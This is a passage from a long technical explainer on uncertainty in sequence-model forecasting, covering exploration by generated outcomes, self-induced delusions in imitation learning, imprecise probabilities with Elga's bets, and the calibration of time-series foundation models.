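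The spread of averages across long rollouts can therefore be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Averages over 1,000 generated tosses of the fair coin mostly lie between 0.47 and 0.53, while for the unknown coin every average is exactly 0 or 1. The same method works for numerical outcomes. Suppose the forecast for a new product's weekly demand has a variance of 400, of which 300 comes from not knowing the long-run average and 100 from week-to-week chance. The forecast for one week gives only the total variance. Averages over 50 generated weeks have a variance of 300 + 100/50 = 302, almost all of which is epistemic.

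Training on next outcomes can produce this behaviour without anyone asking for it. Suppose a network learns from many sequences, each with its own hidden parameter θ. The prediction with the lowest logarithmic penalty is then

p(next outcome | history) = Σ p(next outcome | θ, history) × p(θ | history)

with the sum taken over all values of θ. Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024), in *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a network with enough data and capacity should come to match this average, which includes the epistemic uncertainty in p(θ | history). They add that it covers only the parameter of the current sequence. If every coin in the training data came from one mint and the new coin comes from another, the prediction does not reflect that additional ignorance.

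Generated futures can also mislead if a model's predictions are inconsistent with one another. Suppose a model gives heads a 50% chance now, and would give it 80% after a heads and 40% after a tails. The later predictions average 60%, but exchangeability requires both tosses to have the same chance of heads. Mittal and colleagues show that several transformers designed to ignore the order of past data can still have this fault. In tests on artificial data, an ordinary transformer did about as well as these designs on sequences of the length used in training, did about 10% better on longer ones, and needed less computation.

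### Exploring with generated outcomes

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, turn this into a method for choosing actions. They imagine a table with one row for each action and one column for each turn. Each cell holds the outcome that the action would have on that turn. Anyone who could see the full table would know which action is best on average, so the decision-maker's uncertainty comes entirely from the missing cells. On each turn the method does the following:

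1. It copies the outcomes observed so far into the table.
2. It generates the missing outcomes one at a time, each conditioned on the observed outcomes and on those already generated.
3. It takes the action whose row has the highest average reward.
4. It discards the generated outcomes, records the real outcome of the action, and starts again.

If the model is correct, a generated table has the same distribution as the real one, given everything observed, so the chance that an action is best in the generated table equals the chance that it really is best. Choosing actions with these probabilities is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. The usual version draws a parameter value from the current beliefs and takes the best action for that value, whereas Cai and colleagues draw the outcomes directly.

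Half of the generated tables have only heads in the unknown coin's row, so the player tries that coin on the first turn with probability 50%. If the player doesn't try it, the probability is the same on the next turn. Once the player has tossed the coin, every generated table matches the result, and the player stops exploring.

Other methods use the same model but look only one step ahead. One generates a single next outcome for each action and takes the action with the best result. Another averages many separate draws of the next outcome, which amounts to using its mean. The table gives the expected total payoff when the player chooses between one coin and the safe payment, with ties going to the safe payment.

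| Rule | Fair coin, 10 turns | Unknown coin, 10 turns | Fair coin, 1,000 turns | Unknown coin, 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 6.0 | 7.7 | 600.0 | 799.7 |
| Generate every missing outcome | 5.8 | 7.5 | 600.0 | 799.5 |
| Generate one next outcome | 5.5 | 7.5 | 550.0 | 799.5 |
| Use the mean of the next outcome | 6.0 | 6.0 | 600.0 | 600.0 |

A player who generates one outcome will toss the fair coin half the time forever, because a single imagined heads always beats the safe payment of 0.6. If the player uses the mean instead, they never try the unknown coin. Thompson sampling avoids both errors, but it isn't optimal over a short run. With ten turns, the fair coin has a 17% chance of beating the safe payment by luck, and the rule chooses the fair coin that often.

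Cai and colleagues found both failures in simulations where every rule used the same trained network. Several earlier papers had tested the method that generates one outcome on problems with almost no noise in the rewards. Mittal and colleagues prove that this method's total loss can grow in proportion to the number of turns. In their simulations of choosing between two options over 100 turns, generating whole sequences reduced regret by up to 60%. When the task was to choose which examples to label, generating whole sequences reached the same accuracy with just over a tenth of the labels.

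### What prediction quality guarantees

Regret here is the average reward lost per turn compared with always taking the action that turns out best. For K actions, T turns and rewards between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ √(K log K / 2T) + √(K/2 × excess loss)

The excess loss is how much larger the model's logarithmic penalty is than the true distribution's on an action's whole sequence of outcomes. With ten actions, the first term is 0.11 for 1,000 turns and 0.011 for 100,000. The second term does not shrink as the number of turns grows. An excess loss of 0.01 per sequence makes the second term 0.22, so the guarantee is useful only for a very accurate model.

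The theorem is still remarkable because it uses the loss on recorded data. A method that explores collects its own data, which may be quite different from the records, and theories of reinforcement learning usually require the two to be similar. Cai and colleagues avoid that requirement by assuming that each action's outcomes are exchangeable over time and independent of those of other actions. This may suit news recommendations, but it does not suit the reservoir, where today's release changes what every later release can achieve.

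The lasting second term reflects a real danger. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a safe action succeeds 50% of the time, and a risky one succeeds either 75% or 25% of the time, with equal probability. A model that wrongly gives the 75% case a probability of 1/T² over T turns (one in a million for 1,000 turns) will almost never try the risky action, so it won't collect the data that would correct the mistake. With one action of each kind, the model averages about 0.125 fewer successes per turn than if it always took the better action, however long the task lasts.

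The same screening makes a good model very useful when there are many actions. Suppose a service has 1,000 articles and 10,000 turns, and the headlines leave only ten articles with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being best. If the model is correct, a second bound that accounts for this screening limits regret to 0.16 per turn, compared with 0.59 under the general bound. The model's own probabilities can't reveal whether the screening relied on wrong beliefs, so someone has to check its early predictions against data the model did not choose.

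In an artificial test with ten actions, the method did nearly as well as Thompson sampling with the true probabilities. Cai and colleagues also built a simulated recommendation task from about 11,000 real news articles, using a small language model to process the headlines. For 2,280 articles that the network had not seen in training, intervals for the average click rate reached their stated coverage without later adjustment. An ensemble of 50 networks had extremely poor coverage. Cai and colleagues suggest that disagreement among its predictions measures uncertainty about the average article with a given headline. The networks may all predict a 10% click rate for such articles, although one article gets clicks from 4% of readers and another from 20%.

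Reading the headlines gave the lowest regret, but it only modestly improved on a simple method that ignored them. The method also takes a lot of computation because it must generate many outcomes every turn. Stopping after 500 outcomes per action worked about as well as filling in the whole table. The main test used records of many readers' responses to each article, which a real service may not have.

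In a follow-up, *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend their method to choices that depend on the person. They generate the missing outcomes, use the completed data to fit a rule that matches readers to articles, and apply that rule to the next reader. The rule can include a fairness requirement or a resource limit, and the guarantee compares the method with the best rule of that kind. As before, the model affects the guarantee only through its prediction loss. The theory assumes that recommendations do not affect which readers arrive later.

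### Conditioning on success

Dai and colleagues' method, in-context exploration-exploitation, avoids generating outcomes at decision time. They train a transformer on sequences of attempts at the same task, with each attempt labeled to show whether it beat all earlier ones. On a new task, they set this label to "yes" for every attempt and sample an action from the network's predictions. An action with a 30% chance of beating all earlier attempts should then be chosen three times as often as one with a 10% chance.

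Training data would normally distort these proportions, because the network also learns which actions the data collector preferred. Dai and colleagues correct for this by giving rare actions more weight. With five possible actions, an action the collector took two-thirds of the time gets a weight of 0.3, and one it took 5% of the time gets 4.

They tested the method on finding the lowest of 1,024 points on each of 16 mathematical functions. It needed about as many evaluations as a standard method based on Gaussian processes, a statistical model of unknown functions, but ran much faster. In grid worlds with a hidden goal, it solved new games within tens of attempts, whereas an earlier method of this type needed hundreds. When the collector mostly moved left and the test goals were on the right, the corrected version did clearly better than the uncorrected one.

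The speed comes without a regret guarantee like that of Cai and colleagues. Conditioning on success also has a weakness, which Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) illustrate with a card game in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A player chooses hearts or diamonds three times. Starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows, three diamonds always win, and any other sequence loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, only a third of the winners started with diamonds. A model that conditions on winning therefore opens with hearts two-thirds of the time, even though it would always choose diamonds for the remaining two turns if it opened with diamonds.

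Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, because the model predicts its later moves as if a less competent player would make them. Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. In the card game, the share of diamond openings rises from a third to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. Dai and colleagues' weighting corrects for how often the collector took the current action, but the recorded results still depend on how well the collector played afterwards.

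### How close trained transformers come to the ideal

All these methods depend on how well a network approximates the ideal Bayesian prediction. This is usually impossible to check because nobody can calculate the ideal. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, built an artificial benchmark, MetaHMM, for which they can calculate it. Each sequence comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol from each. They assembled about 12,000 such models from shared parts, so a network has to work out from the symbols which one produced the sequence.

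Gagnon and colleagues trained transformers of four sizes on sequences of 200 symbols and measured the divergence from the ideal prediction at every position. The networks matched the ideal at the start. The divergence then rose, peaking after a few symbols, when many processes still fitted the data, and fell steadily as the sequence continued. The researchers suggest that the networks can memorize what follows the shortest histories, but that there are soon too many possible histories to memorize.

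Larger networks came closer to the ideal at short lengths, but the bump remained at every size. Giving the networks more short sequences in training did not help significantly. The researchers then split the task between two networks. The second network proposed several candidates for the hidden process, the transformer made a prediction for each, and the method averaged the predictions. With five candidates, a transformer with 1.1 million parameters came about as close to the ideal as one with 6.3 million working alone. These counts exclude the second network, which was deliberately large. Splitting the task made the largest transformer's predictions worse.

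These networks are tiny by current standards, so the size of their error is weak evidence about large models. Where the error occurs in the sequence is more informative, because exploration depends heavily on predictions made after only a few observations. Cai and colleagues' network did nearly as well as exact Bayesian inference in a much easier setting, where each action had a single unknown success rate and the network received a summary of past successes instead of having to extract one. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest testing networks separately on short histories, because an average over long sequences would hide the bump in error.

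### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

Even a network that matches its training data perfectly can become certain without evidence when it starts to act. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with an example of two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, which do not show what the expert knew.

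The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks box 1 at random and adds that choice to its history, as in any rollout. Since box 1 always held the prize when the expert opened it, the model predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%.

Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The model treats its own action as if someone informed had chosen it. To avoid the error, it needs to distinguish between conditioning on an action, which means learning that the expert took it, and intervening, which means setting the action without the expert's knowledge. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the two updates are:

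conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action. Before anyone looks inside box 1, the beliefs are as follows.

| What has happened | Chance that box 1 holds the prize |
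|---|---|
| Nobody has chosen a box | 50% |
| The expert chose box 1 (conditioning) | 100% |
| The model chose box 1 at random (intervening) | 50% |

Opening the box ends the delusion in the box example, but when actions repeat, the delusion can grow even as contrary evidence accumulates. Ortega and colleagues describe a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is one of the others, but an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. If the model conditions on its own pull, its probability that arm 3 is best therefore rises from 20% to 33%, and after five losing pulls in a row it reaches 89%. If the model treats its pulls as interventions, the probability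 falls to 8% after one loss and 0.1% after five.

With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong arm in two of three simulated runs of 20 pulls. With intervening, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Intervening is again a form of Thompson sampling, since it amounts to drawing a guess about the best arm from the current beliefs and doing what an expert with that guess would do.

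Language models can make the same error when they continue their own text. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that does not know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model then treats its guess as established and relies on it in the text that follows.

The error could be more dangerous with insulin. Suppose hospital records show steady glucose after large doses because nurses gave those doses to patients who were about to eat, and the records leave out the meals. A model that chooses a large dose itself would then predict a steady reading for a patient who may not be about to eat.

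### Removing the delusion

Someone who has a full causal model, including the hidden fact, can use the intervening formula. A trained network can't switch to that formula because it has learned only one way to respond to its history, so Ortega and colleagues change the training. The network predicts the expert's next action, draws its own action from that prediction and adds it to the history. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what the right action would have been, and the training penalty depends on the probability the network gave to that action. Because the task responds to the network's own action, the network also learns to predict the results that follow from it. In the box example, the network would find a frog half the time and learn to predict 50%.

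This remedy, which they call counterfactual teaching, needs an expert who can comment on situations that the network has created. Recordings of experts are not enough, however many there are. If the network's action differs from the recorded one, the recording does not show what would have happened next, and another recording that starts with the network's action may come from a case with a different hidden fact. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning to act from recordings alone an open problem that requires assumptions about what the experts knew.

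Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own actions and their real results can also work, without an expert. Their model learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from experts who knew the code. The first ten positions of the code were always the same, but the last five changed from game to game, so the model could not know them. It still predicted success after setting them, as if it had known the code. The researchers then let it play and trained it on these games, with the failures labelled correctly. The divergence between its predicted chance of success and the true one fell from 1.386 to 0.177. It opened the lock 17% of the time, compared with 16% before, so retraining mainly improved its predictions of whether it had succeeded.

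To learn from its own actions, a model must be trained on their real results. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text is added back to its training data as ordinary text, training on it only confirms the model's errors. Douglas and colleagues argue that the usual methods for turning language models into assistants, which train them on their own outputs with feedback, may already reduce delusions. This is plausible, but their experiments used only small models and simple games.

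The problem does not arise if the model's input includes everything that influenced the expert's choice. If the records included the position of the prize, conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction. The problem also does little harm when results are informative enough to outweigh the false evidence. If the best slot-machine arm paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a single loss would reduce the odds on the chosen arm to about a third, even with conditioning. The data collector in Dai and colleagues' grid worlds had access to the goal's position, so its moves contained hidden information of this kind. Their method still solved the games, perhaps because reaching the goal produced a clear reward.

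Cai and colleagues' method avoids the delusion in a different way. Their model predicts the outcomes of each action, not which action someone will choose, so a choice on its own provides no evidence about the table. This protection depends on how the training records were collected. If an editor had shown each article only to readers who were likely to enjoy it, the recorded click rates would reflect the editor's knowledge, and the model would predict the same rates for readers chosen at random.

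## Probabilities given as ranges

A forecaster who lacks the evidence to settle on one probability can report a range, such as "between 1% and 10%", or a set of distributions consistent with the evidence. Statisticians and philosophers call such reports imprecise probabilities. They differ from prediction intervals, which give a range for the outcome rather than for its probability.

Suppose the reservoir again holds 95 million cubic metres on the morning of day 4. The forecaster is confident of a 10% chance that 8 million flow in, but can only place the chance of 13 million between 1% and 10%. No other inflow would cause a spill. The penalty is 1 per million released and 50 per million spilled. Releasing the first 3 million lowers the expected penalty at every probability in the range. Releasing a fourth million lowers it only if the chance of 13 million is above 2%, so the range doesn't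 settle whether to release it. If the range were 3% to 10%, the operator could ignore the imprecision and release all 4 million.

### Urns and thin evidence

The best-known argument for ranges comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents it with an urn of 90 marbles, 30 red and 60 blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and four bets each pay the same prize.

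| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. No single distribution can justify both choices for someone who wants the best chance of winning. The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, which requires blue to be more likely than red. With ranges, both choices make sense as caution, because each has a higher guaranteed chance of winning than its alternative.

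People do choose this way, but that doesn't prove that they should. The encyclopedia cites Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who suggest that people bring a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may be able to influence the odds. A player who suspects this could make the same choices even with a single distribution. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than its fame suggests.

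A more direct argument for ranges is that evidence can be too thin to support a single probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects ranges but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Nothing in this evidence seems to favour 54% over 18% as the chance that the next object is toothpaste, and more computing power would not change that.

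A defender of single probabilities can reply that a new observation would move the forecast further when the evidence is thin, which is how the previous section distinguished the unknown coin from the fair one. A forecaster could therefore report "5%, but another day of satellite images would typically move this by 3 points", which shows how thin the evidence is without a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this cannot justify preferring a bet on the fair coin when both coins have a 50% forecast. The objection is correct, but it only matters to someone who already thinks the preference is reasonable.

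Ranges are hardest to avoid when a forecaster knows the probability of each event but not how the events depend on each other. If one river has a 60% chance of flooding and another has a 70% chance, the chance that both flood could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. To give a single figure, the forecaster would have to assume how the two floods are related, possibly without evidence.

A set of distributions can also capture relationships between probabilities that separate ranges lose. In the urn, blue and yellow each have a chance between 0 and 2/3, but their chances add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the set.

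### When evidence fails to narrow a range

The standard way to learn with a set is to update every distribution in it. If a hypothesis has a range of 10% to 80% and the forecaster sees evidence nine times as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival, the new range is 50% to 97%. But a forecaster who reports total ignorance, a range of 0% to 100%, will keep that range after any amount of evidence of this kind, because it can't move a probability of 0 or 1.

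New information can even widen a range, which specialists call dilation. The encyclopedia describes a puzzle by Roger White that involves a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. Someone writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on heads, and hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%. If the coin lands with the claim showing, it has landed heads exactly when the claim is true, so the chance of heads is now as uncertain as the claim, from 0% to 100%. The same happens if the negation is showing. Defenders of ranges compare this to a committee whose members all start at 50% and then give different probabilities because they disagree about the claim. No member has reasoned badly, but an operator who waits for a better forecast may end up with a wider range.

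### Choosing with a set of distributions

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six criteria for choosing with sets of probabilities. The worst-case rule picks the action whose lowest expected value across the distributions in the set is highest. It resembles the max-min rule for prediction sets, but it compares expected values instead of single outcomes. E-admissibility allows any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality allows more, because it excludes an action only if some single alternative is better under every distribution.

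Suppose the chance of an event H is between 10% and 80%, and a player must choose one of three options.

| Option | Expected value if H has a 10% chance | Expected value if H has an 80% chance | Worst-case rule | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if H happens | $10 | $80 | Rejects | Allows | Allows |
| $100 if H does not happen | $90 | $20 | Rejects | Allows | Allows |
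| $40 for certain | $40 | $40 | Chooses | Rejects | Allows |

Whatever the chance of H, one of the two bets is worth at least $50. The worst-case rule therefore selects an option that is not the best under any distribution in the set. At the reservoir, the rule tells the operator to release all 4 million cubic metres, because the worst expected penalty is then 24, compared with 28 for a release of 3 million. The permissive rules allow any release from 3 to 4 million, so the operator needs some other reason to choose a particular amount.

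### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no acceptable rule exists, so a perfectly rational person always has a single probability. His argument uses two bets on H, offered one right after the other.

| | H happens | H does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

The premises are as follows.

1. If a rational person can have a range for H, some acceptable rule must determine what that person may do.
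2. A rational person will accept at least one of the bets, provided that they care only about money, know that both bets are coming and do not change their opinion of H in between. Refusing both pays nothing, and accepting both pays $5 whatever happens.
3. Permissive rules allow the person to refuse both.
4. Every rule that forbids refusing both has some other unacceptable feature.

Someone with a single probability for H automatically satisfies the second premise. Bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. If the probability is instead given as a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Since either bet's expected value could be positive or negative, a permissive rule makes each bet optional and allows refusing both.

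The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted this consequence. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone whose probabilities are ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the encyclopedia, they consider rules that merely permit refusing both bets legitimate. This is hard to accept when the person knows the whole arrangement in advance, because they give up a guaranteed $5 and get nothing in return. The fourth premise is easier to dispute.

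Elga defends it by going through the alternatives. One is to act on the midpoint of the range, here 45%, which leads the person to accept both bets. But under this rule, a ticket that pays $100 if H happens is worth exactly $45 to them, and evidence too thin to support a probability of 45% seems too thin to support that price.

Another proposal is that making a choice narrows the range. Refusing bet A would narrow it to between 60% and 80%, which would make bet B attractive. Elga objects that someone who put on a raincoat would then have to become confident of rain. This objection is convincing, because that person would make the same mistake as a model that treats its own action as evidence.

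### Judging whole plans

A more promising reply is to apply the permissive rule once, to entire plans. Taking both bets is better than taking neither under every probability, so taking neither is not permissible. Taking only A, only B or both is still permissible, because each is best for some probability of H between 10% and 80%.

Elga's objection concerns Sally, who cares only about money. If Sally has refused bet A, her possible gains and losses from bet B are the same as if nobody had offered her bet A. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one case and not in the other. Elga adds that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

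This is a serious problem for a person who considers each choice afresh. It matters less to an engineer designing a controller, because the engineer chooses a policy, which can make later actions depend on earlier ones. A policy that refuses both bets earns $5 less than one that accepts both, whatever the chance of H, so the engineer can rule it out without showing that the second refusal would be irrational on its own.

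### Looking ahead

Under the worst-case rule, the person would instead refuse either bet on its own, because each has a negative worst-case value. But Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, shows what happens when the person predicts their own later choice.

| After bet A | Worst-case value of accepting B | Worst-case value of refusing B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
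| Accepted | $5 | −$5 | Accept |
| Refused | −$7.50 | $0 | Refuse |

Accepting A therefore guarantees $5, and refusing it leads to nothing, so the rule requires accepting both. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the worst-case rule against Elga, who concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his original argument does not refute it. Sally's case does not count against the rule either. Once she has accepted A, bet B removes a risk instead of adding one, so the two choices are different.

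Mahtani points out that the same reply doesn't work for permissive rules. They don't settle what the person will do about B, so the person can't predict that choice when deciding about A. Mahtani also argues that people with ranges will bet unstably and unpredictably, which would undermine looking ahead even under a stricter rule. This matters less for a program that always applies the same rule to the same range. But the program must have the information that bet B is coming. If it treated each offer as the last, it would refuse both under the worst-case rule.

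Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise probabilities are a case of vagueness. According to the encyclopedia, even a successful argument would show only that people who hold ranges of probabilities have trouble making sequences of decisions, not that the ranges misrepresent what they believe. That is a reasonable defence of ranges as descriptions of belief, but an operator who receives a range still has to decide what to do with it.

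### When the best plan does not survive

Looking ahead avoids the problem that Elga's bets pose for the worst-case rule, but the rule's choices can still be inconsistent over time. Suppose a marble is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, and a player wins $90 if it is yellow or matches the colour the player names, either red or blue. Before naming a colour, the player will learn whether the marble is yellow.

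In advance, planning to name blue is the same as taking bet IV, which has an expected value of $60 under every distribution, and planning to name red is the same as taking bet III, which has a worst-case value of $30. A player following the rule therefore plans to name blue. If the marble then turns out not to be yellow, the chance that it is red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is blue is between 0 and 2/3. Naming red now has a worst-case value of $30 and naming blue has a worst-case value of zero, so the player switches to red.

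A player who follows the worst-case rule abandons the plan, even though their goals haven't changed and the plan allowed for this news. This is called dynamic inconsistency. A player who foresees it would pay almost $30 to name a colour before hearing the news. Elga's errata mention this kind of case, in which a player following the rule has to pay to avoid relevant information. With a single distribution, free information never lowers the expected payoff.

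*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) shows that updating every distribution in the set restores consistency if the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of its probabilities for the next piece of news with its probabilities for what follows. The player can then work backwards from the last decision, using the worst case at each step, and reach the same plan that looked best at the start.

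The urn's set of probabilities is not rectangular. The chance of yellow can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red if the marble is not yellow can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, but the urn's known contents link the two. If there are no yellow marbles, for example, the chance of red must be 1/3. Making the set rectangular means including every combination of the two chances, even those the known contents rule out.

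| Event | Range in the original set | Range in the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 to 1 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 0 to 8/9 |

The player now plans to name red and sticks to that plan. But the set no longer reflects the one thing the player knew for certain, that a third of the marbles are red. The player also loses the typical preference for bet IV over bet III. The right set depends on which announcement the player expects. If the announcement were about whether the marble is red, the original set would already be rectangular.

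Rectangularity can also remove constraints that link the steps of a multi-step forecast. Suppose the chance of rain is the same on each of two days, independently, and lies somewhere between 20% and 60%. The chance of exactly one wet day is then between 32% and 50%. A rectangular set lets the second day's chance take any value in its range, whatever happened on the first day, so the chance of exactly one wet day can be anything from 24% to 72%. The forecaster then can't learn anything about the second day from the first day's weather. A rectangular set may be suitable if conditions really can change from day to day, but it is too pessimistic if both days have the same unknown chance of rain.

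### The recent forum debate

People who try to do good on a large scale have taken up the dispute because their projects often have effects that nobody can estimate well. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a forum essay, defends ranges with the example of a campaign to pause AI development, which might reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose someone can't tell which is more likely, and an open letter for a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If they had given each effect a probability of exactly 50%, this small piece of evidence should make one seem more likely. The essay argues that they may reasonably remain undecided, and that a range can represent this state while a single probability of 50% can't.

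One objection is that people usually find some distributions in the set more plausible than others, so they could take an average weighted by plausibility. The essay replies that the weights would often be as arbitrary as the single probability they were meant to replace. It recommends the decision rule maximality, which *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* also puts forward for discussion, and suggests using other grounds, such as moral duties, to choose among the actions the rule permits.

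Another objection is that skilled forecasters who state exact probabilities do better than chance on difficult geopolitical questions. The essay replies that this success may not carry over to forecasts about the distant future, where nobody has a comparable record. Both points seem right, and together they favour single probabilities wherever forecasters can check their forecasts against outcomes. Single probabilities are also easier to check, since no outcome could count against a range of 0% to 100%.

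A third objection is that maximality permits too many choices. The essay cites Andreas Mogensen's argument that it allows giving either to a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria or to one that grants the wishes of sick children, because the long-term effects of population growth are so uncertain. According to the essay, the rule still forbids walking blindly into traffic, and the problem comes from trying to count all effects forever. The objection is much weaker for a reservoir or an insulin pump, where the consequences that matter arrive within days.

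On the other side, Grilo (2026) endorses Elga's conclusion in a forum post named after Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Grilo therefore dismisses a related argument that an action's total effects can never justify choosing it over another, since that argument depends on ranges. A commenter on the post proposed accepting bet A simply to rule out refusing both bets. Grilo objected that ranges are supposed to leave bet A optional. The commenter answered that bet A is optional only when nobody will offer another bet, which is again a case for judging plans as a whole.

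### Training agents to react to the unfamiliar

None of these rules gives a neural network a way to recognize when it has little evidence. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) tried to train this ability into agents with memory. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt within each new one. Standard meta-learning produces agents that maximize expected reward under a single distribution, so they are indifferent to both risk (variation with known probabilities) and ambiguity (unknown probabilities).

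To create sensitivity to risk, the researchers made the training environment react to the agent's own estimates of value. If T(o | a) is the normal probability of outcome o after action a, and V(o) is the agent's estimate of that outcome's value, the altered probability is

ρ(o | a) ∝ T(o | a) × exp(βV(o))

A negative β makes bad outcomes more common in training, and a positive β makes good ones more common. For small β, the agent learns to value an action at roughly its expected value plus β times its variance. With β = −1, a draw from an urn of five green marbles worth 1 each and five red ones worth −1 each would be green only 12% of the time.

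The agents chose between two urns of ten marbles, one of which held marbles of a single colour. Five agents for each setting faced all 66 possible mixtures of red, green and white marbles in the other urn. With β = −1 they mostly chose the single-colour urn, and they took more risks as β increased. With β = 0 they were nearly risk-neutral. In a second version, the agents couldn't see the contents and had 20 draws. Those with β at or below zero always began with the single-colour urn, where one draw reveals the colour of every marble.

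Ambiguity required a different design, so the researchers trained an ensemble of 20 agents on red, green and white marbles. They then trained a top-level agent that received only the average and the spread of the ensemble's value estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which were new to the ensemble and carried a reward of −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the version. The final test used yellow marbles, which no part of the system had seen.

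The ensemble disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles grew. Top-level agents that had lost reward on blue marbles avoided urns with many yellow ones, and those that had gained from blue marbles sought out such urns. The same pattern appeared when agents moved around a small room collecting marbles over 80 steps, with grey as the new colour. The cautious agent picked up fewer grey marbles, and slightly fewer of the valuable green ones because it had more obstacles to avoid.

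The ensemble works like a set of distributions, but the top-level agent doesn't automatically follow a worst-case rule. It learns from experience whether unfamiliar things tend to be good or bad, so an agent whose surprises in training were mostly good would confidently approach something new and dangerous. The method also fails if the ensemble's members make similar predictions about something unfamiliar, as the networks trained on a dry decade did in the first section.

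A network can also output the set itself. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains networks to assign belief to groups of possible answers as well as to single ones, which gives lower and upper bounds on each answer's probability. The thesis reports that these networks detected unfamiliar data better than traditional approaches did, and it adapts the method to language models. But detecting unfamiliar data does not show that the bounds are accurate, and applying the worst-case rule to them protects a user only if the true probabilities lie inside.

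## How well calibrated forecasting models are

Time-series foundation models are large networks that forecast series they were not trained on. Two studies from 2026 compared these models' stated probabilities with what later happened. The first found the models well calibrated. The second covered more models and data and found widespread calibration errors, many of which cancel out when averaged over all forecasts.

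### Four ways to express uncertainty

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the later study, sorts models by what they output for each future step.

| Output | Example | How to get the 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a probability curve | Lag-Llama, which outputs a Student's t curve | Calculate it from the curve, or sample |
| Probabilities over bins | Chronos-T5, which divides the possible values into 4,096 bins | Add up the bins from the lowest until they reach 90% |
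| Quantiles | TiRex, which outputs nine, from 10% to 90% | Read it off |
| Samples | Sundial, which generates whole future paths | Sort 100 samples and take the 90th |

Chronos-T5 feeds sampled values back into itself to reach later steps, so in practice its quantiles come from samples too.

The form of a model's output limits what a user can learn from it. Many models that output quantiles stop at 10% and 90%, so the widest interval they give directly is 80%. The clinic from the stock example needs the 99% quantile of demand, so it would have to extrapolate. If a model outputs 100 samples instead, only about one lies above that quantile, so the estimate would be very rough.

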